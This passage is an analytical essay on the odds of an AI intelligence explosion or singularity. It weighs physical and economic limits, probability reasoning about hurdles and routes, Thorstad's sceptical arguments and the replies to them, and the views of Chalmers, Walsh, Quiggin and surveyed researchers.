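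Some experiments can't be hurried. To learn directly what a drug does to people over ten years, doctors have to wait ten years. They can instead use an early sign, such as a change in the blood, but only after someone has shown that it predicts the later outcome.

It is therefore hard to say how quickly a large number of AIs doing research could produce radical technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that superhuman AI will develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects by placing individual molecules, within a year or two. The forecast assumes that AI will improve very fast once it does all AI research, which Epoch AI finds plausible. It also assumes that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main obstacle to such technologies. Epoch AI replies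 that nobody knows whether this is true, because hardly anyone has worked out how difficult any particular technology would be.

Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number and speed of AI workers and the machines they control, and then estimating the time and resources needed. The only public example it found is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, the 3,000-fold increase in energy that Forethought thinks solar power could provide on Earth would take less than a year. This estimate doesn't include the time needed to build the robots.

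Studies of this kind can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and one got there 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked its successes with hindsight. The debate also lacks an account of how much of such a delay is spent on thinking and how much on physical work. A superintelligence could have saved most of those 41 years if they went mainly into thinking, but far fewer if they went mainly into building and testing engines. Epoch AI is right that this has to be worked out separately for each technology.

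Physics sets a minimum time for the largest projects. Because nothing can travel faster than light, a probe would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, and its first report from there would take more than four years to return.

### What is left of "godlike"

Within these limits, AI could still far exceed human ability. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem in geometry (OpenAI 2026). In October, OpenAI released 372 results from a model that had tried about 4,000 open problems. According to Aaronson, it solved roughly a tenth of them, with about three hours of computing each. In August, the best bound on the permanent that excited Aaronson was only slightly above n² (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*). Three months later, AI had proved one that exceeds every fixed power of n. A proof of the Riemann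 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, followed the same autumn.

Some of these problems may have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. This is a reason not to treat each result as a measure of pure brilliance, but it weakens the sceptic's case just as much, because other fields probably contain neglected easy problems too. However, proofs are unusually easy to check, and the same pace is much less likely where each idea needs a trial, a prototype or a factory.

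However much compute it had, a superintelligence could not know or predict everything. It could not build things instantly, because signals, materials and experiments all take time. It could not solve every problem, because of Turing's theorem, and it very probably could not solve every problem in NP quickly.

But most of what people have asked of gods requires none of these powers. A treatment can cure a disease without being the best possible one, and an army with better judgement and more equipment than its enemy can win a war without a perfect forecast. These limits, like the physical ones Roberts discussed, matter mainly to people who see AI as an infinitely powerful god. Aaronson knows the mathematics of these limits as well as anyone, and he still wrote in November that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity.

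People living alongside a superintelligence would notice that it could not forecast the weather for a particular day next year and that its cures still had to go through trials, but never that it could not calculate the Busy Beaver number BB(230).

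## From possible to likely: how the odds are judged

Many things that physics and mathematics allow never happen, but sceptics still need a reason to call a singularity "unlikely". They could mean that it will probably never happen, that it will probably happen late, or that growth will probably stop at a modest level.

### Never, late or modest

Limits that take time to overcome mostly support "late". In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith gives the example of AI progress slowing to half its present speed, which would delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037. Smith had a deliberate slowdown in mind, but a shortage of chips or electricity that halved the pace would cause the same delay.

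Hard limits support the "modest" view only if they are low. Forethought's estimates leave room for many orders of magnitude of growth. A sceptic therefore needs evidence of a lower limit, perhaps on algorithms or on intelligence itself, but nobody has measured either limit.

The claim that a singularity will never happen is much harder to support. Suppose a singularity needs one more breakthrough, which has a 5% chance of arriving in any year. After ten years there is still a 60% chance that it has not arrived, but after a century the chance is below 1%. The breakthrough has a good chance of never arriving only if the yearly odds keep falling. If they started at 5% and halved every decade, for example, the chance that it never arrives would be about 36%. A lasting ban on AI research could make the odds fall like this, and so could a war that destroyed the chip industry for good, but an engineering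 limit that delays each generation of chips does not.

The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* assigns a 90% probability to an energy limit on computing and 80% to intelligence rising more slowly than compute. It concludes too quickly that if both hold, growth will probably break down before a singularity. One reader replied that the assumptions imply only that growth breaks down at some point. This reader would still call it a singularity if an AI improved itself for a week and stopped after ten doublings beyond human intelligence.

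The author's 90% estimate for the energy limit was also doubtful. The limit included a cost of about one euro for 10²² FLOP, and another reader gave that figure less than a 1% chance of holding as a physical limit. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and using Forethought's conversion of the Landauer limit, one euro of electricity would buy about 50,000 times as much computation. If the two assumptions are independent, the chance that both hold is 72% by the author's estimates, but less than 1% with the reader's estimate for the energy limit.

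### Multiplying the hurdles

A common way to estimate the odds of a singularity is to list its requirements and multiply the chances of meeting each one. Suppose that a singularity by 2040 requires enough electricity, enough chips, a better way for AI to learn, and AI that can do research unaided, and that each has a 70% chance of arriving in time. If the four are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a singularity by 2040 would be unlikely even though each requirement would probably be met.

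A second route raises the odds of success. If it also has four hurdles, each with a 70% chance of being cleared, and the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.76², or 58%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 42%.

| Assumption | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Four hurdles at 70%, all independent | 24% | 42% |
| Four hurdles averaging 70%, with a shared cause | 36% | 50% |
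| Four hurdles at 70%, one cause decides everything | 70% | 70% |
| Eight hurdles at 70%, all independent | 6% | 11% |
| Four hurdles at 95%, all independent | 81% | 97% |

Real hurdles are rarely independent. In the second row, there is a 50% chance that investors are generous. If they are, each hurdle has a 90% chance of being overcome, and if they are not, 50%. The average is still 70%, but a single route now succeeds 36% of the time, because successes tend to occur together. Failures do too, which makes a second route less useful as a backup. With two independent routes at 36% each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 59%, but if both depend on the same investors, it is only 50%.

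The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the hurdles. A sceptic who splits each of the four in two, and still gives each one 70%, ends up with 6%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep the original 24%, each half would need about 84%. Enthusiasts can similarly raise the estimate by listing more routes, since ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

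More time raises the probability of overcoming each hurdle in the chain. If each has a 95% chance of being overcome by 2100, a single route has an 81% chance of succeeding by then. A singularity can therefore be unlikely by 2040 but likely by the end of the century, even though the obstacles are the same.

A hurdle should count in the estimate only if the outcome depends on clearing it. Better software and ordinary silicon could supply enough compute for an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who counts a new computing paradigm among four hurdles should therefore remove it, which raises the estimated probability from 24% to 34%. For a godlike singularity, that hurdle may have to stay.

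### Thorstad's case for low odds

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they have given reason to expect. He does not argue that an explosion is physically impossible. In the version of the hypothesis he criticizes, machine intelligence grows exponentially or faster until machines are at least as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

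One of his reasons is that good ideas run out. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that took over the research would still be left with the harder problems. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one.

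Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If even one of them did not, it would slow the loop.

Computers' abilities have also grown much more slowly than their computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains on the usual measures.

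Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on the advocates. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. It should move a person who began at 1% to 9%, and a person who began at 20% to 71%. Much of the disagreement about the odds may come from people's starting probabilities, which the evidence about chips and algorithms does not settle.

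### Replies to Thorstad

Economic models treat the shortage of ideas as a threshold that AI has to clear. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth accelerates in the long run if and only if a quantity r\* is above 1, which works out as

r\* = λm / β

Here λ is again the return to adding researchers, β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and m is the percentage rise in research capacity when technology improves by 1%. In the long run, m equals the smaller of two rates: how fast better technology adds effective compute, and how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

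Suppose λ is 1 and β is ½. If the tasks left to people limit m to 0.4, r\* is 0.8 and growth slows. If they limit it to 0.6, r\* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Thorstad is right that one bottleneck can prevent an explosion, but only if it is tight enough.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and judges it "very unlikely" that unexpectedly difficult research would block explosive growth. Even if technology improved slowly, an economy could keep adding artificial workers by building more computers. That would require a great many factories and power stations, so the argument gives more reason to expect explosive growth eventually than to expect it soon.

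Thorstad's use of the chip record is also open to question. Nick Bostrom modelled the growth rate of intelligence, I, as design effort divided by difficulty. If effort rises in proportion to I and difficulty falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², which is the case r = 2 of the growth equation. Thorstad objects that improving hardware has become more difficult, and cites the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law.

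But Bostrom defines difficulty as the effort needed for each added unit, not for each doubling. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, and so did the number that engineers added each year. The effort behind each added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With that decline, Bostrom's equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth if AI did the research and its effort rose with the number of transistors. Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are not intelligence, is much better.

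The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because the usual chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. Thorstad invited advocates to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR has since proposed one, the time horizon, but Ord warns that it partly measures reliability.

A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, argued that the strongest argument for an explosion depends only on AI making research much cheaper, as in Ord's labour explosion, and not on measuring intelligence. The reader also disputed the burden of proof, because some analyses find that the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and a continuation of that pattern would not be extraordinary.

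Other long-run patterns have broken, however, including the one in world population growth. A famous 1960 extrapolation of that pattern had the population reaching infinity in 2026.

In another exchange, a reader thought that a few days of explosive growth might be enough for a singularity. The reply was that growth that soon stops resembles the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Both views can be right, because the outcome depends on how far ability rises before growth stops.

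Some philosophers have taken a middle position. *Rebooting the singularity*, which introduces a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, answers recent sceptics and argues that people should take the hypothesis more seriously. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against that smaller claim, because they work best against growth that continues for many orders of magnitude. They support expecting modest growth from self-improvement rather than none.

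### Chalmers on what could prevent an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the hypothesis but allowed an unusually long time for it. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argued that, unless something intervened, human-level AI would arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades after that, and superintelligence within decades more. A sceptic who thinks only that the singularity will come late could accept all of this.

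Much of the argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The thesis fails if returns diminish quickly. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, the final machine would be only about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible partly because the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without being able to design a computer.

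Chalmers also considered whether machines might keep improving at programming without getting better at anything else people care about, such as science or making peace. He regarded this as an open question but expected enough abilities to improve together to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first. Smith similarly thinks frightened governments could slow AI but doubts they could halt it completely.

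A permanent refusal to build the machines is one of the few things that would make it likely that a singularity never happens. Such a refusal has almost nothing to do with the Landauer limit or the price of chips, and it is not part of the sceptical argument from hardware.

### Walsh on superhuman AI without a runaway

The computer scientist Toby Walsh separated two predictions that people often combine. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, written in the mid-2010s, he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth was improbable. He thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves, "painfully".

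Walsh illustrated diminishing returns with a system in which each gain is half the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. Gains that shrink by a constant ratio always have a ceiling, but it can be high, depending on the size of the first gain and how quickly later gains shrink. If the first step adds half of the original intelligence, as Walsh's limit implies, the total approaches 2 times the original. If the first step adds ten times the original, the total approaches 21 times. If the first step adds half but each later gain is 90% of the last, the total approaches 6 times.

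He thought another of the strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at self-improvement. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but these advances had not made deep learning itself better, and people had made every improvement to the algorithms.

That evidence is now out of date because AI has helped design OpenAI's latest models. The distinction has held up better. AI already far outperformed most people in programming contests when it did worse than them in METR's NanoGPT test.

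### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin looks for the limit in what customers will pay. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always 20 years away. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (late November 2026), he asks how much more computing people buy when its price falls.

Economists call this the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1.5, each halving of the price raises total spending on computing by 41%, and ten halvings raise it 32-fold. If it is 0.5, ten halvings cut spending to 1/32 of its original level. If it is exactly 1, spending stays the same. It has stayed so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has been roughly constant.

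According to Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and that share improves at the pace of Moore's law. Communications was an early example around 1990, when technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70%. Five years at 70% produce a 14-fold improvement.

Below 1, AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. Quiggin now finds this outcome a bit more plausible, though he says no one can tell for sure. If it happened, companies would lose most of the money they have put into data centres, and the building boom would stop.

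A collapse in investment would slow the part of the self-improvement loop that depends on more chips, much as Dettmers expects rising costs to do. A laboratory could still use the chips already installed to improve software. Elasticity can also change when the product does. If AI became able to do whole jobs instead of parts of them, customers might want far more of it at the same price. Quiggin's argument therefore lowers the odds of an early explosion in hardware but hardly affects the odds over a century.

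### What researchers think the odds are

Few researchers have estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion, and those who have were answering different questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers to such questions had changed little over the years.

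The 20% estimate applies only if such machines exist. Someone who gave them a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date would have to put the chance of both developments at 10%. The question also sets a limit of two years, so a researcher who expected an explosion after five years could have answered 0%. The survey is good evidence that most researchers think a very sudden explosion is unlikely, but it provides little evidence of what they think about a slower one.

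Chalmers gave a probability only for an earlier step, human-level AI. In 2010 he thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Interviews give more detail about people's reasons but no odds. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of that automation, though they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

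Twenty out of 25 is a share of the participants, not an 80% chance of anything. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. People who study self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

A long list of famous names doesn't establish a probability either. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their involvement shows that the subject has become respectable since Chalmers complained that academics ignored it. In July, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts rejected Altman's claim that the singularity has begun, arguing that AI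 cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself more intelligent. METR's finding in October that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes it harder to defend the claim that AI cannot make itself more intelligent, although people still direct the work.

These groups may disagree for reasons other than technical knowledge. Hinton, for example, has attributed his pessimism about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasts about AI depend more on beliefs about history than on the technology, particularly beliefs about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether past trends will continue. They also point out that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. A forecast that convinces investors and governments can therefore raise the odds of what it predicts.

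### Forecasts that have already failed

Enthusiasts have long predicted dates that proved wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production to technology and thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, largely by extrapolating hardware trends.

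Kurzweil's economic forecasts also look doubtful. In 2005 he wrote that by 2040 growth would make the debts that worried economists at the time look trivial. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that more than half of that period has passed and questions whether any of his forecast feels true.

These failures are strong evidence against confident dates but much weaker evidence against the mechanism. Adams had no explanation of how coal would lead to infinite thought, whereas AI systems now do a measurable share of AI research.

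Sceptics have made different mistakes, often by treating whatever was missing at the time as the lasting obstacle. Noosphere89 doubted that quantum computers would be practical before 2100, and Dettmers thought chips had stopped giving better value in 2018. Chalmers, though no sceptic about the singularity, wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck in AI and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. Within a few years, neural networks began breaking records in speech recognition. The researcher Yann LeCun explained that they had not done so before because "they were not big enough".

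Two of the older forecasts contradict each other. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, while Chalmers said he would be surprised if even human-level AI arrived before about 2040. It will be clear by the end of 2030 which of them was wrong.
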